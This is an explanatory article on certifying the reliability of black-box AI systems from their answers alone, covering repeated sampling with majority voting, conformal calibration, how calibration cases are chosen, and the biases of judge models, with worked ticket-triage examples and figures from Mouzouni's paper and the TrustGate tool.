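# Certifying the reliability of AI systems from their answers alone: repeated sampling and conformal calibration

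## What a reliability certificate says and how it is produced

A reliability certificate for an AI system is a statistical statement of how often the system answers acceptably on one defined kind of task. An evaluator computes it using only labelled test cases, often a few hundred, and the system's answers to them. The evaluator asks the system each question repeatedly and then applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to give a guarantee about new ones. The method also produces a short list of candidate answers for any single case.

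A retailer might want to sort incoming support tickets into five queues: billing, delivery, returns, account access and technical faults. A vendor offers a sorter as a web service. The retailer's program sends the text of a ticket to the vendor's interface (an API) and gets back the name of a queue. The retailer can't inspect the language model, prompt, help-page search or settings that produce the answer. Before the sorter goes live, the retailer has to know how often it will pick a suitable queue for the tickets that actually arrive, and whether that is often enough. Mouzouni (2026) poses this question for AI systems in general in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, with ticket triage as an example.

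The system under test is everything behind the interface, treated as one unit. If the vendor rewrites the prompt or swaps the model, the result is a different system and needs its own certificate. The workflow class is the defined kind of task to which the certificate applies, in this case the retailer's tickets in their usual mix of common and rare, easy and hard. An answer is acceptable if it passes the task's stated test of correctness. A ticket may have several acceptable answers. For example, a complaint about a late parcel that the customer now wants to return could properly go to delivery or to returns.

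### Why the answer varies, and what "black-box" rules out

The sorter may put the same ticket in different queues on two calls. A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The probability of token i, with score z_i, is e^(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, so a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out.

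Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, distinguish this deliberate randomness from an unintended kind. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly shift the scores. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't guarantee identical output. In the exact-repeat tests of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. The texts at temperature zero still shared most of their words, so many of the differences were probably only in phrasing. Some models don't let users set the temperature. GPT-5 is one of them, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*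 (2025).

"Black-box" means that the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights (its learned numerical parameters) or its token probabilities, which would otherwise be an obvious measure of confidence. In practice, token probabilities are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them on request.

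### Self-consistency and conformal prediction

Calling the sorter once on each labelled ticket would be enough to give an unbiased estimate of its average accuracy, but it would reveal little about any particular ticket. For example, one call cannot show that the sorter gets a given ticket right on only half of all calls.

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it gives each answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to get better answers, not to certify reliability. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many lines of reasoning for the same question (40 in their main experiments), discarded the reasoning and took a majority vote over the final answers. The idea was that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more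 often than incorrect ones do. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training or labels.

Mouzouni reuses the vote as a measurement, with the evaluator recording how the answers rank by frequency. Agreement alone can't certify reliability, because a sorter that wrongly sends every refund request to returns will do so ten times out of ten, and more samples only make the mistake look more certain. Someone therefore has to check the ranking against known answers.

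Conformal prediction makes no assumptions about how the model works and, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), only "minimal assumptions on the distribution of the data". *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with an image classifier and about 500 labelled images that the classifier has never seen. Each image gets a score that is high when the classifier gave the true label a low probability. The evaluator finds a cut-off such that roughly 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new image, the evaluator collects every label whose score is at or below the cut-off, and the resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

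That last property is called coverage. It is averaged over the random draw of both the labelled cases and the new one, so it can be 99% on easy images and 60% on hard ones. The guarantee holds even if the scores are noise, but the sets then become large and uninformative.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and future cases would not change their joint distribution. Tickets drawn at random from the same stream satisfy this. The assumption fails if someone picked the calibration tickets because they looked tricky, if the tickets date from last spring and a new product has since changed what customers complain about, or if the system is updated between calibration and use.

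### The four steps on one ticket

Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice and I can't log in to see the invoice." The ticket and the counts below are invented, but the procedure is Mouzouni's.

1. Sample. The evaluator sends the ticket K times, here ten, as separate calls with no memory of one another.

2. Group. The replies include "Billing", "billing queue" and "This belongs in account access". Replies that mean the same go into one answer group (Mouzouni's term is "canonical class"). For queue names a simple text-matching rule will do. Free-form answers may need a judge model, meaning a language model that decides which replies are equivalent. Evaluators also use judge models for a separate job, labelling answers as acceptable, where the judge's errors become part of the certificate's definition of correctness. Here grouping leaves seven replies for billing and three for account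 access, so billing is the most frequent answer.

3. Calibrate. The evaluator repeats the first two steps on n labelled tickets, the calibration set, and gives each a rank score: the position of the first acceptable answer group when the groups stand in order of frequency. If billing is acceptable for the double-charge ticket, its score is 1. If only account access is, its score is 2. If the only acceptable queue was technical faults, no sample contains it, and the ticket scores 3, one place past the last group observed. That extra place belongs to the abstention flag, a marker that an acceptable answer may lie outside everything sampled.

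4. Certify. The scores now yield a threshold and a headline number. Say there are 199 calibration tickets and the retailer tolerates an error rate α of 10%. The threshold M is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, here 200 × 0.9 = 180. If 170 tickets score 1 and at least ten of the rest score 2, the 180th score is a 2, so M = 2. The reliability level is the number of calibration tickets whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1: 170/200, or 85%.

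When a new ticket arrives, the evaluator samples and groups replies as before and returns the top M entries as the prediction set. With M = 2, a ticket with the same seven-to-three split gets the set {billing, account access}. With M = 3, the set would also include the flag. If all ten replies say billing, the flag ranks second, and M = 2 gives {billing, flag}. The flag is included there because M exceeds the number of distinct answers observed, so it doesn't indicate that the ticket is difficult.

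Because of the flag, there are two ways to count successes. Raw coverage is the share of cases whose prediction set contains an acceptable answer. Coverage-or-abstain also counts cases where no sample contained an acceptable answer and the set carries the flag. The conformal guarantee is that coverage-or-abstain is at least 1 − α for any system, provided the tickets are exchangeable and the calibration set is large enough for the chosen α. This follows because, under exchangeability, a new ticket's score is equally likely to take any place in the order, ties aside.

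The guarantee holds for "any system whatever", even one that is always wrong. Suppose that, for every ticket, a sorter gives the same wrong queue on all ten calls. Every calibration score is 2, the threshold is 2, and every set consists of one wrong queue plus the flag. Coverage-or-abstain is 100%, so the guarantee is met, but raw coverage is zero and nobody should deploy the sorter. The reliability level, also zero, shows this failure. A certificate that reported only the guaranteed quantity would therefore be close to useless for a release decision.

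### A number for the class, a set for the case, a rule for acting

The procedure gives the retailer a reliability level and a prediction set. For day-to-day operation, the retailer also needs a rule for when to act on an answer. These three are easy to confuse.

The 85% reliability level applies to the workflow class as a whole. It estimates how often the most frequent of ten answers is acceptable across the retailer's tickets, so it is relevant to deciding whether to release the sorter. It isn't the probability that the double-charge ticket went to the right queue. It also isn't strictly the accuracy of a sorter that makes one call per ticket in daily use, because a single reply and a vote among ten replies can have different error rates.

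A prediction set lists the queues to consider for one ticket. Its 90% guarantee is an average over the whole class of tickets, so a clerk who sees {billing, account access} can't conclude that this pair has a 0.9 probability of containing an acceptable queue.

The retailer might use a rule that routes a ticket automatically if at least nine of ten replies agree and otherwise passes it to a person. To justify this rule, the retailer needs to know the error rate among the tickets routed automatically. Neither the 85% nor the threshold of 2 gives that rate, so it requires a separate calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates call this problem selective classification. They note that the ordinary conformal step can't control this error rate, because accuracy among the answered cases may not rise steadily as the required confidence goes up. Choosing the cut-off takes a different statistical procedure.

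### Where the method comes from

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. The original form refits the model for every candidate answer, which is impossible for a system behind an API. In 2002 Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou introduced the "split" version, which leaves the model unchanged and needs only held-out labelled cases. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal prediction" in 2003.

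The first applications of conformal prediction to language models relied on token probabilities. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu et al., 2023) used the probabilities a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., 2023) extended the approach to free text with a calibrated rule for when to stop adding sampled answers to a set.

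Methods that use samples alone followed in 2024. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) observed that conformal prediction only needs the answers in the right order, for which a few dozen samples can be enough. Estimating the missing probabilities from answer frequencies would take far more. They calculated that pinning down one probability to within a percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes 9,604 samples. Because many answers tie on frequency when there are few samples, they added measures of how scattered the replies are and how close each is in meaning to the most common one. In *ConU*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) also combined frequency with similarity of meaning, assuming that at least one sampled answer is correct. Mouzouni's abstention flag is for cases where that assumption fails.

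Both 2024 methods aim to produce small, reliable sets of answers for individual questions. Mouzouni uses the same kind of samples with a cruder score, the rank alone, to produce one number per system and task for deciding whether to release the system. Where token probabilities are available, they carry more information than sample counts, and methods that use them can produce smaller sets. But sampling works with nearly anything that answers questions, provided someone can say which answers are equivalent.

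Mouzouni published the paper in February 2026 and revised it that November. The paper lists two affiliations, the Open Institute of Technology and the Paris company Cohorte AI. Cohorte AI publishes TrustGate, an open-source tool that implements the method, so Mouzouni has a stake in the method's adoption. The tool's home page, *TrustGate*, lists the same four steps. The tool can automatically fail a software build if the reliability level falls below a chosen minimum.

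The tool's users can easily run into the confusions described above. According to the package page, Cohorte AI's *theaios trustgate*, the tool can run alongside a live system in two modes. The "sampled" mode makes K calls per question and returns a prediction set for that question. The "passthrough" mode makes one call and attaches the reliability level of the whole workflow class to the individual reply, where a reader could mistake it for the confidence in that reply. The tool's explanatory page, Cohorte AI's *Concepts*, also says a level of 98% means that the top answer is correct for "at least 98.0% of questions". Mouzouni's revised paper contradicts this, because it defines the reliability level as a point estimate, which can be above or below the true rate. Anyone who wants a floor has to compute a separate lower confidence bound from the same count.

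## Choosing the cases and labelling them

The calculation behind a certificate does not check the calibration cases or their labels. If the cases differ from the tickets the sorter will later receive, or if wrong answers are labelled acceptable, the reliability level will be inaccurate, and no later step will reveal the error.

### How narrow the workflow class should be

A reliability level is an average, so it stays informative only while the mix of cases stays roughly the same. Suppose the retailer's sorter picks an acceptable queue for 95% of ordinary tickets and 55% of technical ones. If there are four ordinary tickets for every technical one, the level is about 87%. If a faulty product then raises the technical share to half, the true rate drops to 75%, although the sorter hasn't changed.

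The reliability of a single AI system can differ widely between tasks. Mouzouni measured a reliability level of 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and 69.9% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Pooling the two benchmarks would give a number that depends mostly on how many cases came from each.

A retailer that expects such swings should certify technical tickets separately, and probably also any tickets where a mistake does far more harm, such as reports of fraud. It has to separate them by something it knows before the sorter answers, such as the web form a ticket came through. Otherwise nobody can tell which certificate applies to a new ticket. Splitting also means more labelling, because every class needs its own labelled cases.

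It's best to write down the channel, language, dates, exclusions and what counts as an acceptable answer before drawing any cases. An evaluator who settles these afterwards can raise the reliability level by dropping whichever category the system did badly on.

### Where the cases come from

The best source of cases is a random draw from production logs, which makes exchangeability plausible as long as the stream of tickets is stable. A retailer that hasn't launched its sorter can use old tickets from its help desk, though customers may write differently once they know software reads their messages.

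Cohorte AI's *Getting Your Questions*, a guide for users of the TrustGate tool, also recommends logs. It advises sampling randomly and then removing duplicates, keeping one version of each question. But after duplicates are removed, the sample no longer reflects how often each question is asked. Suppose 40% of tickets are about where a parcel is, and the sorter always handles those correctly but gets only 80% of the rest right. Its true rate is 88%, but if only one parcel ticket is kept, the measured level falls to about 80%. If the sorter instead got every parcel ticket wrong, its true rate would be 48%, and the measured level would still be about 80%.

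Near-duplicates should stay in the sample in the same proportion as they arrive. A reviewer can label identical tickets once to save effort, as long as every copy is counted. Bursts are a separate problem. A courier strike might produce 80 versions of one complaint in an afternoon, which together carry little more information than a single ticket and make the sample unlike a normal month. Drawing the sample from a longer period helps.

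For systems without logs, the guide suggests having a language model write the questions. Its template calls for 100 questions that are "representative of actual production traffic", but also for hard questions, edge cases and unusual phrasings. The model has never seen the retailer's traffic, so the proportions are a guess. The guide then encourages users to add "the questions that keep you up at night". In a hybrid option, users start with 20 real questions and have a model write 80 more that cover topics and phrasings missing from the first 20, so four-fifths of the set is deliberately unlike the real sample. These sets are good for finding failures before launch, but none of them is plausibly exchangeable with future tickets.

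The same goes for cases an expert has hand-picked because they are difficult or important. Mouzouni points to a weighted form of conformal prediction that can correct for a mismatch. This requires knowing how much more or less likely each kind of case is in future use than in the calibration set, and there is usually no way to find that out for hand-picked or invented questions.

If an evaluator splits a public benchmark at random into calibration and test halves, the halves are exchangeable no matter how its makers chose the questions. The resulting certificate is valid for more questions from that benchmark, but not necessarily for anything else. Contamination makes this worse, because the models may have been trained on the questions and their answers. All five of Mouzouni's benchmarks are public. Contamination affects both halves alike, so the conformal guarantee still holds, but the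 reliability level overstates how well the system does on unfamiliar questions. Mouzouni advises anyone deploying a system in a new domain to calibrate on queries from that domain.

### Answer keys and unit tests

Labelling from an answer key usually takes the least work and gives the most consistent labels. The retailer may already have a key in its records of which queue eventually resolved each old ticket. The key should list every acceptable answer for each case. For the late-parcel ticket, a key that lists only returns would make delivery count as a mistake, although both are acceptable.

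For program code, the evaluator can run each answer against unit tests. The label then doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks, but passing only shows that the code is correct on the inputs the tests cover. The labels can also change between runs. When Mouzouni re-ran GPT-4.1's stored HumanEval answers, raw coverage moved from 0.707 to 0.720 because some programs hit the time limit in one run but not the other.

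### What a human reviewer has to mark

When there is no answer key or test, someone has to read the answers. In the first version of Mouzouni's paper, the reviewer sees the question and the system's most frequent answer, and marks that answer right or wrong. These marks are enough to calculate the reliability level, which depends only on the number of cases with a rank score of 1.

Checking only the top answer for each ticket isn't enough to find a threshold above 1. In the earlier example, the threshold was the 180th smallest of 199 calibration scores, and 170 tickets scored 1. If the reviewer only rejected the top answer on the other 29, the 180th score could be 2, 3 or the place of the abstention flag. If at least 180 top answers are acceptable, the threshold is 1 and no further checking is needed. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work down the ranking for each rejected ticket until an acceptable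 answer turns up or the list runs out.

Cohorte AI's *Human Calibration* describes a TrustGate questionnaire that collects the full information in one pass. TrustGate samples and groups the replies, selects a random subset of cases (typically 50) and writes them to a web page that the evaluator can email to a domain expert. For each case, the expert sees all the candidate answers in random order, without frequencies or ranks, and picks the acceptable one or "none of these". TrustGate then looks up the rank of the chosen answer. Hiding the ranking keeps the expert from leaning towards the system's most frequent answer, except when all ten replies agree and only one candidate appears.

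One of the design's two weaknesses is that the expert can pick only one answer. Suppose a ticket gets six replies of "delivery" and four of "returns", and both are acceptable. If the expert picks "returns", the ticket scores 2 when it should score 1, which makes the system look worse than it is.

The second weakness could make the system look more reliable than it is. According to Cohorte AI, a "none of these" verdict means an infinite score, but the label file the expert returns omits those cases. Suppose that out of 50 tickets the expert picks the most frequent answer on 40, the runner-up on four and "none" on six. The reliability level is 40/51, or 78%. If the six are left out, it rises to 40/45, or 89%. Anyone who certifies from such a file should check that the missing cases still count as failures.

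The paper's two versions also differ on how much reviewing is needed. The first says that "fifty quick judgments are the entire human effort". The second calls for a few hundred labelled cases, and in it Mouzouni calculates that with 50 labels and a 90% target, actual coverage can fall below 85% about one time in nine. The tool's package page still advertises 50 items in ten minutes, while Cohorte AI's guide to questions rates 50 as reasonable for an initial assessment and uses "high-precision" only for 250 or more. Roughly ten seconds per item may be enough for ticket queues, but it looks optimistic for the questionnaire's sample question about the standard treatment for a heart attack.

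Reviewing only the doubtful cases saves labels but misses the mistakes the system makes confidently. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested a sounder method. They sorted a model's answers into bands by its self-reported confidence, drew answers at random within each band and weighted each band's results by its size. This works even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, was 2.5 percentage points when each band got labels in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so banding helped slightly with proportional allocation and made the estimate worse with equal allocation.

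### How well a judge model labels

TrustGate lets a judge model replace the human reviewer, an option Cohorte AI describes as "fast but less rigorous". The package page recommends a cheap model such as GPT-4.1-nano, saying the judge only has to extract short strings and compare meanings. That may be true when the judge matches answers to a key, but deciding which answer is acceptable without a key is much harder. The judge also gets the answers in ranked order, whereas a human reviewer gets them shuffled.

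Mouzouni tested the larger GPT-4.1 as a judge. It received each question and the first reply from the system under test, without a reference answer, and returned a score, with 0.5 or more counting as approval. The other two benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BigBench MovieRec, where the system picks a film to recommend from a list.

| System that answered | Benchmark | Answers approved | Answers truly correct | Verdicts matching the truth | Wrong answers approved |
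|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 98.6% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 96.2% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | BigBench | 73.6% | 75.2% | 60.0% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | HumanEval | 91.5% | 64.6% | 61.0% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU | 90.0% | 78.6% | 85.0% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MMLU | 76.6% | 66.6% | 84.4% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MMLU | 85.8% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 67% |
| Mistral Small | MMLU | 83.4% | 72.2% | 83.6% | 50% |

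The judge approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers. The 94% figure, from GSM8K, is imprecise because only 32 of the 500 answers were wrong. On HumanEval, the judge couldn't run the code, and its approval rate exceeded the true accuracy by 27 percentage points.

A judge's approval rate can be close to the true accuracy even when many of its individual judgments are wrong. On BigBench, the two rates were within two points of each other, but the judge was right about only 60% of the individual answers. The published rates imply that it approved about 24 of the 31 wrong recommendations and rejected about 26 of the 94 correct ones, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

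On MMLU, GPT-4.1 caught more of the other models' mistakes than its own. Perhaps it tends to accept answers it would have given itself. A stronger system's errors may also be harder to spot, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither easily explains the gap between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small.

We can infer little from these figures about judges that have a reference answer or can run code, because their task is easier. Newer judges may also do better without such help, but they can still approve many wrong answers. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 approved 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

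### Why more judge calls don't remove the bias

Suppose an evaluator estimates a system's accuracy by averaging a judge's verdicts over N answers. Mouzouni splits the mean squared error of this estimate, which is the average of its squared distance from the truth, into two parts (leaving out a negligible remainder):

mean squared error = b² + (σ² + V)/N

Here b is the judge's bias, the average difference between its verdict and the truth. σ² is the randomness in its verdicts on the same answer, and V is the variation from one answer to the next. Asking the judge repeatedly about each answer shrinks only the σ² term. Judging more answers shrinks the whole second part, but neither approach affects b².

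For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, the bias is 17 points. The random error with 500 answers is under one point, so almost all the error is bias, which extra calls can't reduce. A majority vote over up to 20 judge calls lowered the BigBench approval rate only from 73.6% to 72.8%.

Judges can also be less consistent on individual cases than their averages suggest. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar had four judge models assess summaries of documents and looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. The average rate of these inconsistencies was only 0.8% to 4.1%, but between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one.

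They also used conformal prediction to turn the judges' scores on a five-point scale into sets of plausible scores. The sets averaged about three of the five possible scores for a summary's relevance and 4.9 for its fluency and consistency, so the latter excluded almost no scores. The criterion mattered more than the choice of judge. An evaluator who must use a judge will therefore probably gain more from defining "acceptable" more precisely than from looking for a better model.

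### The self-graded TruthfulQA certificate

Mouzouni's fifth benchmark, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that call for free-form answers. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero and without reference answers, sorted every sampled answer into "correct" or "incorrect", and the same verdicts served as the labels. When GPT-4.1 was also the system under test, it judged its own answers.

It earned a reliability level of 96.8%, the highest in the paper. This number shows that GPT-4.1, the judge, approved of its most frequent answer on about 97% of the questions. The conformal guarantee holds, but "acceptable" here means "acceptable to GPT-4.1". The judge's own accuracy on this benchmark is unknown, because the measured accuracy is by construction the judge's approval rate.

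The same judge gave Llama 4 Maverick a level of 85.3% and Mistral Small 84.8%. GPT-4.1 may really be more truthful, or the judge may favour its own answers. Mouzouni offers the partial reassurance that raw coverage was similar for all three, at 96% to 98%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the thresholds differed. GPT-4.1's threshold was 1, while the other two needed a threshold of 2, and with only two possible groups, a set of two contains both "correct" and "incorrect". Even an impartial judge could be wrong about the facts. In the second version of the paper, Mouzouni acknowledges the basic problem and recommends using labels from fixed rules wherever possible.

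### How false approvals inflate a certificate

Suppose again that there are 199 calibration tickets and the error tolerance is 10%. The most frequent queue is acceptable for 159 tickets and wrong for the other 40, and the runner-up is acceptable for at least 21 of those 40. With correct labels, the reliability level is 159/200, or 79.5%, and the threshold is 2.

If a judge supplies the labels, and it approves all 159 good answers and 60% of the wrong ones (24 tickets), the count of apparent successes rises to 183 and the reliability level to 91.5%. A release rule that requires 90% would then pass a sorter that is wrong on a fifth of its tickets.

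The threshold, which is the 180th smallest score, also drops to 1 because 183 scores are now 1, so each prediction set shrinks to a single queue. The certified coverage is 90%, but these sets will contain a truly acceptable queue only about 80% of the time. A larger calibration set labelled by the same judge would give the same wrong result with more apparent precision.

### Correcting a judge with a human-labelled sample

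If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs in each direction, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (p − f)/(s − f)

Here p is the share of all answers that the judge approves, s is the share of correct answers it approves, and f is the share of wrong answers it approves. In the ticket example, p is 92% (183 of 199), s is 100% and f is 60%, so the estimated accuracy is 0.32/0.40, or 80%. Lee and colleagues also show that a judge's approval rate can be higher or lower than the true accuracy. If a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its approval rate is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

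To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample that the judge has also labelled. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the confidence interval faster. In one of their examples, getting an interval less than ten points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited answers labelled by the judge.

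The correction works badly when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference. Mouzouni's MMLU figures imply that GPT-4.1 approved about 99% of its correct answers and 86% of its wrong ones. If those rates also held on TruthfulQA, which nobody has checked, the certified 96.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 83%. Each extra percentage point of approval would raise that estimate by nearly eight points.

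Finding enough wrong answers is also difficult. In the ticket example, a person would have to check about 200 tickets to find 40 of them, and those 200 human labels already give a direct estimate of the sorter's accuracy, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The judge-based estimate would have a standard error of 3.9 points from the uncertainty in f alone, so in this case the judge saves no human work.

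Choi and colleagues found that this is common. They had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, and compared the number of human labels needed to correct the judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. Using the judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as measuring accuracy directly. A judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct. The calculation leaves out the labels used in searching for wrong answers, so real savings are probably even rarer.

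The alternative is to use the judge's verdicts to supplement the human labels. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's verdicts over all cases, then adds the average difference (human minus judge) on the cases both have labelled. It can give less variable estimates than the 1978 formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests estimators in simulations with 2,000 cases, of which about 20, 100 or 200 have human labels. Lee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can become biased if the human-labelled sample differs from the cases the judge scores, so the safe choice is to have people label a random subset of the calibration set.

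### When the threshold rests on noisy labels

These corrections adjust an average but don't identify which calibration cases are mislabelled, so they leave the threshold uncorrected. Work on conformal prediction with noisy labels addresses the threshold. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that calibrating on noisy labels guarantees coverage of the noisy labels, but that coverage of the true labels requires a further condition. It is enough that true labels score at or below the chosen threshold at least as often as noisy labels do.

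Some noise satisfies this condition. For example, if a tired reviewer occasionally clicks a random queue, the errors mostly push scores up, which makes the threshold too cautious. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) describes the same effect for numerical predictions, where noise that spreads the labels out preserves coverage but makes the prediction intervals very wide.

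An evaluator can recover the lost precision if the label errors are random and their rate is known. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm for the case where a fraction ε of labels has been replaced by labels drawn uniformly from k possibilities. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm measures how often the sets contain the noisy label, subtracts ε times the rate at which they would contain a random label, and divides by 1 − ε. Suppose there are five queues, each set contains one queue, and ε = 10%. A random label then falls in the set 20% of the time. If the sets contain the noisy label in 84% of cases, the corrected rate is (0.84 − 0.02)/0.9, or 91%, so the evaluator can keep the smaller sets. The guarantee is slightly weaker than usual, with an allowance for the size of the calibration sample.

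A lenient judge breaks the condition by systematically approving plausible wrong answers, which in the ticket example were the sorter's most frequent ones. This pushes scores down and makes the threshold too low. The uniform-noise correction doesn't fit this pattern, and it also needs a fixed list of possible labels, which open-ended tasks lack. If the threshold has to hold for truly acceptable answers, it is safer to have people label the calibration cases.

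## Sampling the system repeatedly

The evaluator sends each labelled ticket to the sorter K times. The counts give only a rough estimate of how likely each answer is. If seven of ten replies are "billing", the probability of getting that answer on any one call could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.93. Rare answers may not appear at all. An answer with probability 0.1 has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten calls (0.9^10) and a 12% chance of not appearing in twenty. But the method needs only the order of the answers, which becomes stable quickly when one answer is well ahead.

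### When the vote settles on a wrong answer

Suppose a ticket has only one acceptable queue. Let p be the probability that a single call returns that queue, and q the probability that it returns the most likely wrong one. (Grouping replies that mean the same thing can raise p.) As K grows, each queue's share of the replies approaches its probability, so the most frequent answer ends up right if p > q and wrong if q > p.

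A vote over enough calls is almost always right if p, the probability of the correct answer, is greater than q, the probability of the most likely wrong answer. This holds even when a single call is usually wrong, as when p is 0.4 and the wrong queues have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first version of Mouzouni's paper used one half as the dividing line for p, and the second version corrected this to a comparison with q. A p above one half is still sufficient, because every wrong answer must then be less likely.

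Now suppose p is 0.35, q is 0.45 and a third queue gets the remaining 0.2. One call is right 35% of the time. A vote over 50 calls is right about 21% of the time, a vote over 100 calls about 13%, and a vote over 500 less than 1%. With more calls, the observed shares approach 45% for the wrong queue and 35% for the acceptable one, so the wrong answer looks increasingly well established. Mouzouni calls this a "stable hallucination". The acceptable queue eventually ranks second, so the ticket gets a rank score of 2.

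Several acceptable answers can split the vote. If delivery and returns are both acceptable and each has probability 0.3, while billing is wrong and has probability 0.4, a single call gives an acceptable answer 60% of the time, but a vote over many calls almost always picks billing. Voting over many calls tends to give an acceptable answer only when the most probable acceptable group is more probable than the most probable wrong one.

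Across a whole workflow class, more calls help on some tickets and hurt on others, so accuracy can rise and then fall. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern and traced it to a mix of easy and hard questions. For example, suppose every ticket has only two possible answers, and p is 0.8 on 60% of tickets and 0.4 on the rest. One call is right 64% of the time. A vote over seven calls is right almost 70% of the time, but with unlimited calls accuracy drops to 60%, because the vote then gets every easy ticket right and every hard one wrong.

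### How fast the error falls

When p is above one half, a short argument limits how often the vote can be wrong. The vote can fail only if the acceptable queue gets at most half of the K replies, because with more than half no rival can match it. Its expected share is p, so its observed share would have to fall at least p − 1/2 below expectation. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) states that the average of K independent values between 0 and 1 falls at least t below its expectation with probability at most exp(−2Kt²). Setting t = p − 1/2 gives:

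probability that the vote is wrong ≤ exp(−2K(p − 1/2)²)

Taking K ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²) is therefore enough to keep the error below a target δ. With p = 0.7 and a target of 1%, this is 4.605/0.08, or 58 calls after rounding up. With p = 0.55 and the same target, it is 922 calls.

These numbers are conservative. For p = 0.7, an exact binomial calculation shows that 31 calls are enough, even if all the wrong replies name the same queue. With ten calls, the bound allows an error of 45%, but the true error is at most about 10% if ties are broken at random.

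The same counting works for lower places in the ranking. If the acceptable answer ranks r-th or lower, at least r − 1 other groups are as large as its group or larger, so it has at most K/r of the replies. When p is above 1/r, the probability of this is at most exp(−2K(p − 1/r)²).

When p is below one half but above q, the number of calls needed depends on the gap between p and q. Mouzouni proves that the error is at most 2exp(−K(p − q)²/8) for any number of answer groups. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives a tighter bound, in which each rival with probability q contributes at most (1 − (√p − √q)²)^K to the error. In the example with p = 0.4 and a strongest rival at 0.3, an error of 1% takes about 4,200 calls by the first formula and 640 by the second. Making hundreds of calls per ticket is impractical, so these bounds are more useful for understanding the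 vote than for choosing K.

### Measured error on five benchmarks

Mouzouni drew 20 samples per question at temperature 0.7 and measured the error rate of the most frequent answer among K = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples. The table shows GPT-4.1's error rate with one sample and with ten, and the share of questions for which none of the 20 samples was acceptable. On TruthfulQA, the judge model classified answers as right or wrong.

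| Benchmark | Test questions | Error with 1 call | Error with 10 calls | No acceptable answer in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 6.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 409 | 3.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 500 | 21.2% | 20.2% | 15.2% |
| BigBench | 125 | 24.8% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 82 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 26.8% |

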